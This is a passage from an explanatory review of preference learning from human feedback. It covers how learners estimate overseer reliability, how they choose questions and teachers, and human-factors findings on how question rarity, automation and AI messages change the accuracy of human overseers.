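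The remaining proposition is that if the overseer never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting explanations however low β̂ is. This holds if the learner is unsure only about which option is better, but it can fail if the learner is also unsure how much better that option is. Suppose the true gap in reward is 0.2 and the learner is also considering a gap of 1. When the overseer picks the better option, a learner with β̂ = 1 calculates that this choice had a 55% chance under the true gap and a 73% chance under the larger one, so it will lean towards the larger gap.

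Lee and Ok (2024) found a similar problem when estimating how much a user cares about qualities such as helpfulness and humour, in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*. They proved that the standard method, with a finite β̂ and randomly chosen comparisons, isn't guaranteed to reach the user's true priorities. Its estimate can drift towards an extreme, such as that the user cares only about humour. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues proved that a learner reaches the true reward if it knows each teacher's β and every β is positive and finite. The drift therefore seems to come from using the wrong β.

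All three propositions are about interpreting answers. To see whether β matters more for interpretation or for choosing questions, Ghosal and colleagues ran four versions of their learner. Each used either the true β values or a default of 1 to choose questions, and either of the two to interpret the answers.

In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. Using these true values to choose questions was especially important because the default β was too low for comparisons, which the researchers explain harmed the choice of questions more than the interpretation of feedback. In another simulation, the default was too high for all three kinds of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable. There, using the true values to interpret feedback had a large effect.

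The first simulation is evidence against always underestimating β, because underrating comparisons made the learner's best source look worse than it was. But the simulation doesn't isolate this effect, since the same default also overrated demonstrations tenfold. In the example with Omar, underrating was harmful but overrating was worse. A learner could perhaps use its best estimate of β to choose questions and a lower value to interpret the answers. This would keep most of the protection against mistaken answers without steering the learner away from a good source.

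Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult by giving the controls a slippery response. For each goal, they fitted β̂ from the other four goals and compared the results with those from assuming β = 1.

The fitted values improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was particularly large when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback. But the study had only seven participants, and the researchers had to assume that they could adopt an assigned goal as if it were their own. The learner also seems to have chosen from feedback that people had already given, so its choices could not have affected how well people judged.

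### Choosing whom to ask

A learner with several overseers also has to decide which one to ask each question. Barnett and colleagues showed that a less rational teacher can be more informative, so asking the overseer with the highest β is not always the best policy.

One experiment used 21 simulated teachers, whose rationality (β) was evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and a learner trying to find out what makes a restaurant good. At each of 100 steps, the learner received a random pair of restaurants and picked the teacher whose answer should reduce its error most. It learned more accurately than learners that always asked the most rational teacher, picked teachers at random or always asked one with β = 1. At first it mostly chose teachers with high β, who could tell it which features were good or bad. It later moved to teachers with lower β, whose mistakes helped it work out how much each feature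 mattered.

The strategy depends on the learner knowing β. If a teacher with β = 1 compares restaurants with a gap of 1, a learner that thinks the teacher's β is 3 will infer a gap of only 0.33. A learner that deliberately chooses to learn from mistakes can therefore reach a precise but wrong answer.

Freedman and colleagues added a penalty for each question and had the learner plan several steps ahead. At each step, their Active Teacher Selection algorithm chooses between acting on what it knows and asking a particular teacher. In the main test, it recommended conferences to a student who wanted relevant research papers. It could ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, to compare types of paper. Over 20 versions of the task, it earned more reward than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it chose which professor to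 ask than when it chose only when to ask and was assigned a professor at random.

Freedman and colleagues estimate each teacher's β beforehand, from how often the teacher picks the better of two particular items, and then hold it constant. The algorithm therefore can't detect that a teacher has become tired or careless. The learner could instead revise β as it works, but the researchers note that this would make the planning problem harder to solve. In a simulation with two teachers, whose β values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.061. This implies a typical error of about 0.25, which is a quarter of the better teacher's β but 25 times the worse teacher's.

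The researchers also warn that estimates of β could reflect seniority, education or cultural background, which could lead the system to ask some groups too rarely. They suggest checking the estimates for bias and setting fairness limits on how the system distributes its questions. Even without such bias, the annotator who looks best on current estimates may not be the best one to ask, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024). The survey compares this to choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player has to try machines that currently look worse to find out whether they are.

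Both algorithms received their pairs at random and chose only the teacher. Liu and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which the learner chooses the comparison and the annotator together, with a separate β for each person. They note that many methods assume a person's expertise is the same in every context. A learner that assumes this will also send medical questions to an annotator who judges poems well.

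### Why close calls are hard to avoid

A learner can't find out everything about a person's preferences by asking easy questions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an official who must decide whether to quarantine travellers during an outbreak. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so the learner can't tell from that decision how the official weighs freedom against public health. It can learn more from the decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, because officials with different priorities would make different choices.

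In one model, an official quarantines anyone whose probability of infection exceeds some threshold. A learner that watches these decisions can find the threshold only from cases near it. Halving the margin of error requires about twice as many decisions, and if cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs about ten times as many. If no cases fall near the threshold, the learner can't locate it precisely, however many decisions it sees.

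This is compatible with the case for easy questions. "Do you eat meat?" is easy to answer, but the app can learn a lot from it because people answer it differently. Early in learning, the app has many such questions. Later, all the preferences it still considers possible predict the same answers to the easy questions, so only close calls can distinguish between them.

But Laidlaw and Russell assume the official applies the threshold consistently, however close the case is. They allow for officials who ignore some of the evidence, but not for officials who become more erratic near the threshold. The standard choice model predicts that officials will do this. Suppose the app thinks either of two dishes is equally likely to be better. An answer from Nadia, whose β is 3, provides 0.72 bits of information if the gap between the dishes is 1, but only 0.06 if the gap is 0.2. The app would need about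 a dozen answers about the near-identical soups to learn as much as it would from one answer about plainly different dishes.

If close calls are so noisy, choosing questions carefully might be no better than choosing them at random. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, using simulated people who judged moral dilemmas, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They found that the result depended on where the noise came from.

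When people had stable preferences but made more mistakes on close questions, a method based on information gain beat random questions even at high noise levels. A simpler method, which asked the questions closest to its current dividing line between "yes" and "no", lost its advantage as the noise increased. When people's priorities varied from one question to the next, neither method did much better than random. If priorities changed partway through, both methods could do worse than random, because they had chosen their questions using answers that no longer applied.

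Real people show some of this inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study that repeated six comparisons in each session. On some of them, participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and they seemed to do so more often when they found the comparison difficult. Many participants also changed how much importance they gave to different patient characteristics between sessions. A single β can represent the extra mistakes on difficult comparisons, but not the changing priorities.

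### Choosing comparisons for language models

Researchers disagree about which pairs of replies are best for training a language model. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), some methods choose the pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality, assuming annotators will judge these more reliably. But the learner can already predict most of those judgments. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, argue instead for moderate gaps, combined with pairs that cover a wide range of replies.

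A simple case shows why moderate gaps work well and how β̂ determines what counts as moderate. Suppose the learner knows that two options differ in one feature, such as length, and wants to find out how much that feature matters. A bigger difference in length makes the answer depend more strongly on the unknown quantity, but if the difference is too big, the answer becomes a foregone conclusion. The standard statistical measure of how much an answer sharpens an estimate, called Fisher information, is highest when:

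gap = 2.4 / β̂

An overseer whose β matches β̂ is right about 92% of the time at this gap. If β is half of β̂, accuracy falls to 77%. The ideal gap for Nadia is 0.8, but an app that estimates her β at 12 will choose a gap of 0.2 and ask her about the near-identical soups.

Oh and colleagues avoid estimating β when personalising a language model. Their program asks the user to compare two replies, chosen to split its current beliefs about the user's preferences roughly in half. After each answer, it lowers the probability of preferences that conflict with the answer but never rules them out. In simulations with three qualities to weigh, this method estimated the user's priorities better than asking random questions did at every noise level tested. Varying the built-in allowance for error from 10% to 30% changed the results little, whereas the standard method was sensitive to the assumed β.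 But because the allowance is the same for every pair, the program doesn't account for close pairs being harder to judge, and so doesn't avoid them on that basis.

The opposite approach is to model the overseer in more detail. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that uses a separate β for each feature of each question, which allows for a person who notices how fast a robot moves but not how close it comes to a vase. A β of zero means the person did not consider that feature, so the robot learns nothing about it from the answer. The robot chooses questions by information gain, so it asks about pairs that differ in the features it still needs to learn about.

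It is less clear whether choosing comparisons improves language models in practice. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its method consistently beat the alternatives for training reward models on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random selection when models learned directly from comparisons of their own new outputs. The researchers suggest that careful selection added little because the models had already learned so much and produced such a rich pool of replies. They tested one selection method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other AI models as judges, so larger models or human annotators could give different results.

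In robotics, human labels seem to affect whether choosing questions helps. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used error-free simulated answers for its main experiments, then tested labels from crowd workers on 12 simulated control tasks. With the crowd workers' labels, none of the methods did better with questions it chose than with random ones. Noise in the labels is one plausible reason. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes a selection method for language models, also predicts that such methods will perform alike on very noisy data.

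Tests on existing datasets can't show how the choice of questions affects the people answering. In the experiment on Anthropic's data, for instance, annotators had given all their answers before the algorithm selected anything, so selecting many difficult pairs couldn't make them tired or bored.

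## How does what the overseer is asked change how well the overseer judges?

The standard choice model treats the overseer's reliability, β, as fixed. A learner can make the overseer less accurate by asking about options that are close in value, but this doesn't change β. In the model, the number and content of earlier questions have no effect on accuracy. Experiments on people who inspect, monitor and label things contradict this.

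In many of these experiments, participants search for a weapon in a suitcase or a scratch on a circuit board, and usually there is nothing to find. These tasks are closer to checking an AI's work for the occasional serious error than to comparing two AI outputs, which is a quite different part of oversight.

### Rare errors

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. The share of targets they missed was about four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

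The effect seems to occur in real workplaces too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of the cases they saw had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers in that session, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The radiologists also knew that the second session was a study, but motivation is an unlikely explanation because one would expect them to try harder for apparently real patients.

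People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or because they become more reluctant to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two explanations in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). They found a large shift towards answering "absent" (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in the ability to tell targets from harmless items. The size of the shift is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger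 shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

A shift like this can mislead a learner that tracks accuracy. Suppose Omar checks the dinner app's menus for dishes that would make a guest ill, and 1% of menus contain one. At first he flags 84% of the dangerous menus and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones. After weeks of safe menus, he wants stronger evidence before he flags a menu. If his threshold rises by one standard deviation, he flags 50% of the dangerous menus and 2% of the safe ones.

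| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous menus missed | 16% | 50% |
| Safe menus wrongly flagged | 16% | 2% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 97% |

The app would rate Omar as having become an excellent judge, although he now misses three times as many dangerous menus. No value of β can represent this change, because β describes how often people err, not which kind of error they tend to make. The Dawid–Skene table of each annotator's answers could show the change, but only if the app had enough dangerous menus to fill in the row for them.

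Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because they could infer from a long run of confirmed "absent" answers that targets were rare. Annotators of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. They might also err in the other direction. In some classification tasks without feedback, people broadened their idea of a category as examples of it became rarer. An annotator who sees fewer and fewer harmful replies could start to call milder ones harmful, and the learner would have no sign that the standard had changed.

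A change of threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets more often. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute most of the misses to attention drifting from the task. Rarity also does not always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such increase in its task, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

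If overseers miss errors because errors are rare, showing them more items that contain errors should help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only occasional bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. These bursts also led to more false alarms, as expected if they lowered people's threshold for reporting a target. Simply inserting test cases may achieve less. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, doing so did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

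Annotators who must choose between two replies can't answer "absent", so this bias can't arise in the same form. It could arise when they can also call a tie or report that a reply is unsafe. It should matter most for people who approve or reject an AI's actions, because the AI's errors become rarer as it improves.

### Working alongside a reliable machine

Overseers often watch a machine while they do something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants with the constant system noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the alternating system noticed about four-fifths.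 People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of these faults.

In a later review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that this kind of complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This suggests that an overseer with several tasks needs fewer of them, and that extra questions could do harm if they draw attention away from monitoring.

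Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied people checking a machine's finished work. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

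The difference is not firmly established, because it is significant only on a one-sided test and rests on five defects per person. The students viewed the image of each board through a small window that they moved with a mouse, so the researchers knew where they had looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, took about the same time, and reported trying hard and feeling responsible. The researchers suggest that the students beside the robot searched in the same way but paid less attention to what they saw.

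This suggests that a learner may not be able to detect slackening from the time people spend on each question. Asking for more checks of the same kind might not help either, since the students already looked at nearly everything. The partner's record seems to matter more. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies of human pairs did not find that people reduced their effort when working after a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner could make them try harder.

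No one in these experiments compared AI outputs, but the circuit-board task resembles a common arrangement in which an AI marks suspected problems in a document or program and a person then checks for others. Approving a coding agent's requests is also similar, except that the person has an interest in letting the work continue.

### Needless alerts

An overseer can also get too many questions that turn out not to matter. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students doing a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be genuine. Someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms and can't tell which are genuine ignores three-quarters of the real emergencies.

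Doctors seem to behave similarly. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computer reminders. The likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell with repeated reminders about the same patient. The data came from ordinary work rather than an experiment, so the visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

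Asking fewer questions should help with alerts, whereas adding items looked promising for rare errors. These findings are compatible because people respond to the share of items that deserve attention, which rises when a learner adds real faults and falls when it adds empty warnings. If an app asked Nadia to confirm every ingredient in case one was dangerous, it would train her to press "confirm" without checking.

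Comparisons differ from alerts because every answer about a real reward gap gives the learner information. But the annotator can't see that gain, so a long series of pairs that look identical might feel as pointless as a series of false alarms. None of these studies tests whether it does.

### What the overseer knows about the machine's doubts

A learner that hands a difficult case to its overseer can explain why and give its own best guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both messages. Their AI judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, and deferred to a person when it was unsure. They asked 198 people to judge 80 of the deferred photographs. Each person saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's guess, and some with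 both.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate, but they didn't measure how long people took.

Showing people the AI's guess lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the guess was right exactly half the time, but wrong guesses hurt accuracy more than right ones helped, because people and the AI tended to find the same photographs hard. Where the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, and seeing its guess by itself raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. Where it was wrong, people's own accuracy was close to chance, and seeing the wrong guess lowered it by 8.7 points. People were also more easily swayed when they felt less confident.

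The volunteers who originally labelled these photographs were individually right about 96% of the time on a broader set. A learner that used this figure to estimate reliability would badly overrate the people it deferred to. The comparison isn't exact, since different people judged the deferred photographs and the researchers picked a particular mixture. But any learner that estimates reliability on ordinary cases and then asks only about the hardest ones could make this mistake.

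Bondi and colleagues doubt that the specific effects of the two messages will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with different expertise. But the reason the guesses did harm could well apply more widely. If a learner asks for help only when it is unsure, its guesses will be poor on the questions where people see them.

### Hard questions for experts and novices

Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, found a similar problem with machine suggestions when they ran active learning with real annotators. Two linguists, one an expert in the Mayan language Uspanteko and the other new to it, labelled the grammatical parts of Uspanteko words. A program chose clauses in the order of the text, at random, or according to how unsure it was about them. Under each rule, the linguists worked both with and without the program's suggested labels. The researchers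 retrained the program on the new labels after each of 56 rounds, so in this experiment people's answers did affect which questions came next.

The linguists' labels matched an earlier set of expert labels much less often on the clauses that the program found hard:

| Clauses chosen | Suggestions shown | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | No | 73% | 75% |
| At random | No | 70% | 74% |
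| By uncertainty | No | 61% | 60% |
| In order | Yes | 67% | 73% |
| At random | Yes | 68% | 73% |
| By uncertainty | Yes | 60% | 60% |

The expert's surprisingly low scores show how a reliability estimate can go wrong. She had changed her analysis of the language since the earlier labels were made, and she often used a new label for Spanish loanwords that automatically counted as an error. When the same clause came up twice, she labelled 88% of its parts the same way both times, compared with 82% for the newcomer. The newcomer took about twice as long over each part, which probably made his labels more careful.

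Training on harder questions still produced a better program in most conditions. Without suggestions, choosing questions by uncertainty rather than at random reduced the program's errors by about 6% for the expert and about 7% for the newcomer, given the same annotation time. With suggestions, it reduced errors by about 4% for the expert but increased them by 9% for the newcomer.

In their abstract, Baldridge and Palmer recommend random clauses with suggestions for the newcomer, but in their detailed results, hard clauses without suggestions did very slightly better. The newcomer could therefore cope with hard clauses or with suggestions, but not with both. Baldridge and Palmer point out that annotators are especially likely to get hard examples wrong if they trust the program's suggestions. However, the study had only one person at each level of expertise, so the effects of expertise can't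 be separated from those of individual habits.

The experiment shows that the same selection rule can suit one annotator and not another, which a learner can't discover if it assumes a single β for everyone. The linguists' lower accuracy under uncertainty selection doesn't mean they became worse judges, because the clauses were harder. Labelling word parts is closer to ordinary AI training than watching engine gauges is, but it still doesn't involve comparing options.

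The number of questions can also be a poor measure of the work involved. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long people took to judge whether words were positive or negative. Labeling one word took 4.4 seconds, while ranking four words and marking where the positive ones ended took 17.3 seconds. With simulated annotators, their learner reached 75% accuracy after 1,310 labels or 191 rankings. Rankings therefore cut the number of questions by 85%, but cut the time by only about 42%, from 95 minutes to 55. The learner can choose questions by how much information they provide per second of answering time. It assumes that this time depends on the question's type and length, not on how many questions the person has already answered, so it can't account for tiredness.

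### Questions as messages

Besides changing how carefully or willingly people answer, questions can change what people believe about the learner. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, consider a robot that puts away dishes. It has already learned that it should stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. It asks a person to choose between a low movement that stacks the dishes and a high one that doesn't. The robot can learn about height from the answer, but the person may wrongly conclude that it hasn't learned about stacking.

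The researchers' model of this inference describes what the robot has learned by two numbers for each feature of the task: the average value it would choose if it acted now, and how much that value would vary. Together these numbers form a list, z. The person works out the same averages and variations, μ and σ, from the movements in a question Q, and judges how likely the robot would be to ask it:

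P(Q given z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

People expect the options to look like what the robot has learned, and to differ only where the robot is unsure. They combine the evidence from the options in the last few questions.

Suppose that each feature runs from 0 to 1. The robot is certain about stacking (average 0, variation 0) and unsure about height (average 0.5, variation 0.3). Its question compares two movements, one scoring 0 on both features and the other scoring 1 on both, so each feature has an average of 0.5 and a variation of 0.5. The squared distance from what the robot has really learned is 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.54, which gives a weight of exp(−0.54), or 0.58. If the robot were just as unsure about stacking as about height (average 0.5, variation 0.3 for both), the squared distance would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the weight 0.92. A person who first thought these two cases equally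 likely would now believe there is a 61% chance that the robot is unsure about stacking, rising to 80% after three such questions.

The robot could instead ask a *revealing* question, one that makes the person's belief about it as accurate as possible. For example, both movements could stack the dishes while their height rises and falls in different ways. But if both have the same average height, the answer teaches the robot nothing. The researchers therefore have the robot maximise a sum:

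information gain + λ × (probability the person gives to what the robot has really learned)

The setting λ determines how much the second part counts. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions gradually become more revealing.

To test whether people can infer what a robot has learned from its questions, the researchers showed 50 people online a series of revealing questions from a robot arm that was unsure about one or two of three features. Participants correctly judged which features it had learned. A follow-up with another 50 people found no significant difference between questions that conveyed the robot's knowledge of all the features at once and questions that conveyed its knowledge of one at a time. Since all of these questions were designed to be revealing, the survey can't show that people interpret ordinary questions as the model predicts.

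The researchers then simulated 100 people answering 20 questions from a robot arm and from a self-driving car. Questions chosen only for information taught the simulated people no more about the robot than random questions did. Questions chosen only to be revealing taught the robot about as slowly as random ones. The combined method taught both the people and the robot well, provided that people remembered about three recent questions. But the simulated people drew conclusions using the same model that the robot used to choose questions, so these results can't confirm the model.

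Two studies with a physical robot arm provide more direct evidence, although each had only ten participants. In the first, people answered eight questions for each of three tasks under both methods. They rated the robot's final learned behaviour about equally for the two methods, but found the combined method's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on what the robot still had to learn.

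In the second study, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, but let it learn where to put the cup. After 12 questions chosen only for information, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of its three preferences. After 12 questions chosen by the combined method, they correctly identified the one it had failed to learn.

The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes, and could stop and deploy it at any point. By the researchers' measure, the robot was typically ready after two to four questions. When questions were chosen only for how informative they were, every participant continued to the limit of 12 questions without deploying the robot. With the combined method, they deployed it after about six.

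People needed to answer fewer questions here because they could tell when to stop. Under the purely informative method, most of the later questions were unnecessary, and the robot's efficient way of learning had made its teachers distrust it without good reason. The study doesn't establish whether participants answered more accurately once they understood the robot, which a change in β would require.

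This experiment's format is the closest of these to comparing AI outputs, because people chose between two options. But the robot's movements differed in two or three features that the researchers had explained in advance, and Habibian and colleagues expect that with more features, it would be harder to convey everything at once. Two chatbot replies can differ in many more ways, and an annotator may not know which difference prompted the question.

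A question can also reassure people when it shouldn't. Nadia's app keeps asking her about pairs of lentil soups that differ only in the cumin and never contain peanuts. If she interprets questions as the model predicts, she will conclude that the app already knows to leave peanuts out.

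## When does the loop correct itself, and when does it feed on itself?

The learner's estimate of its overseer's reliability affects which questions it asks, and those questions affect how accurately the overseer answers. Whether a wrong estimate corrects itself depends on the direction and strength of the estimate's overall effect on the overseer's accuracy.

### A small model of the loop

The model below is only an illustration, and its curves are invented to show what can happen.

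Let r be the dinner app's estimate of Nadia's accuracy, and let A(r) be her actual accuracy when the app holds that estimate and acts on it. After each round of questions, the app moves its estimate part of the way towards the accuracy it has just observed:

new r = r + k × (A(r) − r)

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how far r moves. The examples here use k = 0.2, so the app closes a fifth of the difference each round. The first examples also leave out luck, so the app observes A(r) exactly.

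The estimate r stops moving when r = A(r), that is, when the app's belief about Nadia's accuracy is true. This resting point is stable if r returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose r rises by 0.01. If the slope of A is 0.5, Nadia's accuracy rises by only 0.005, so r is now too high and falls back. If the slope is 2, her accuracy rises by 0.02, so r is now too low and keeps rising. With small steps, a resting point is therefore stable if the slope of A there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

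Large steps can also make r overshoot the resting point each round if A slopes steeply downwards. With a slope of −3 and k = 0.6, each overshoot is 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the app's trust in Nadia swings between too high and too low. A small enough k prevents this.

### If trust only brings harder questions

Suppose that the app's trust affects Nadia only through the difficulty of her questions:

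A(r) = 1.15 − 0.4r

When the app estimates that Nadia is right half the time, it gives her easy questions, and she gets 95% of them right. When it estimates that she is right 95% of the time, it gives her hard ones, and she gets 77% right. The estimate stops changing only at 1.15/1.4, or about 0.82. If it is higher than that, hard questions lead to mistakes, which lower it. If it is lower, easy questions lead to correct answers, which raise it. Wherever the estimate starts, its distance from 0.82 shrinks by 28% each round, so the loop corrects a wrong estimate rather than making it true.

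However, the 0.82 depends partly on how hard the app makes Nadia's questions. Suppose Omar is 10 percentage points less accurate than Nadia on the same questions, so his curve is 1.05 − 0.4r. The app's estimate of his accuracy settles at 0.75, only 7 points below hers, because the app has been giving him easier questions. An app that compared their running accuracies would underestimate the difference between Nadia and Omar.

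### If trust makes the overseer better

Trust could also improve Nadia's judgment. If the app relies on her, she may take more care, and she gets practice at difficult choices. If it doesn't, she may answer a stream of trivial checks without thinking. Here is a curve with this property:

A(r) = 0.55 + 0.4 / (1 + exp(−20 × (r − 0.75)))

Her accuracy is close to 55% when the app's estimate of it is low and close to 95% when the estimate is high, and most of the change happens between estimates of about 0.65 and 0.85. The estimate now has three resting points. The middle one, at 0.75, is unstable because the slope there is 2, while those near 0.56 and 0.94 are stable.

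If the app's estimate r starts at 0.70, Nadia gets 66% right, so r falls. At the lower r she gets fewer right, so r falls again. If r starts at 0.80, she gets 84% right and r rises. The table compares these two starting estimates under both curves.

| Round | Harder questions, start at 0.70 | Harder questions, start at 0.80 | More effort, start at 0.70 | More effort, start at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
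| 5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Eventually | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

The results in the last two columns differ only because the app started with different beliefs about Nadia. This self-fulfilling loop is hard to detect because the app's final estimate is accurate in both cases. An engineer who compared the app's estimate of 56% with Nadia's record would find that she was right 56% of the time, and might conclude that the estimate was sound. Good trust calibration therefore doesn't show that the oversight is as good as it could be.

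Luck matters most near the middle resting point. Suppose the app starts with r at 0.74 and asks 20 questions in the first round. Nadia can expect to get 14 or 15 right. If she gets 14, r falls to 0.73, but if she gets 16, r rises past 0.75 and then tends to keep rising. Later luck could still reverse the direction, but the further r has moved, the more luck that would take.

In practice, both effects would probably occur together. If we subtract 0.4 × (r − 0.75) from the effort curve to represent harder questions, the two stable points move closer together, to about 0.63 and 0.87, but both remain. Harder questions would remove the self-fulfilling beliefs only if their effect were steep enough to bring the slope in the middle below 1.

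A slope above 1 is a demanding condition. Over some range, a 10-point rise in the learner's trust must improve the overseer's accuracy by more than 10 points. The closest measurement in the experiments described so far is from Bondi and colleagues, whose participants became 3.5 points more accurate when they learned that an AI had deferred to them, while the effort curve assumes a range of 40 points.

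Weaker feedback can still exaggerate differences between people. If A is a straight line, a difference in skill between two overseers turns into this difference at rest:

difference at rest = difference in skill / (1 − slope)

A slope of 0.5 turns a 5-point difference in skill into a 10-point difference in both estimated and actual accuracy. The same formula, with the slope of −0.4 from the harder-questions case, gives the reduction from 10 points to 7 for Nadia and Omar.

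### What a learner gains by allowing for difficulty

A learner can avoid the first kind of feedback by estimating β instead of plain accuracy. When the app moves Nadia on to the soups, her accuracy falls from 95% to 65%, but her β̂ stays near 3 because it doesn't depend on which questions the app chose. The app can therefore compare Nadia and Omar fairly even if they answered different questions.

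The learner can also detect real changes sooner. If Nadia gets bored and is right about only 55% of the soups, β̂ falls to 1. An app that recorded only accuracy would show a drop from 95% to 55%, but not that three-quarters of it came from the harder questions.

But the correction is only as accurate as the learner's estimate of the gaps. If the app overestimated how much the soups differ, it would lower its estimate of Nadia's reliability because of its own mistake.

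Allowing for difficulty doesn't prevent a self-fulfilling loop either, because on the effort curve the app's distrust changes Nadia's β itself. A learner that measured β perfectly would correctly find that she had become a poor judge, but it couldn't tell from her answers alone that she would judge better if it trusted her more.

### Misuse and disuse of automation

Researchers have studied this kind of loop for much longer with the roles reversed, where people decide how far to trust a machine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this work. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator might trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

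Overtrust tends to lead to *misuse*, which is relying on automation that can't do the job. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust tends to lead to *disuse*, which is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

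In Lee and See's account, trust and reliance form a closed loop. What operators see of the automation shapes their beliefs about it, and those beliefs shape their trust. Trust, along with factors such as workload and confidence in their own skill, determines whether they use the automation, which affects what they see of it next.

Distrust can perpetuate itself, because an operator who doesn't use the automation learns little about it and has no reason to trust it more. Overtrust can too. Operators monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even if it sometimes fails. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust could lead one person to switch the automation on and another to work manually, after which the first person's trust grows and the second's declines.

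The result resembles the two ends of Nadia's effort curve, but the mechanism is different. A pilot's distrust doesn't make an autopilot fly worse. The pilot's belief is false, and it is self-sealing because no evidence arrives to correct it. The app's low estimate of Nadia, in contrast, is true because the app has made it true.

### Gao and Lee's model

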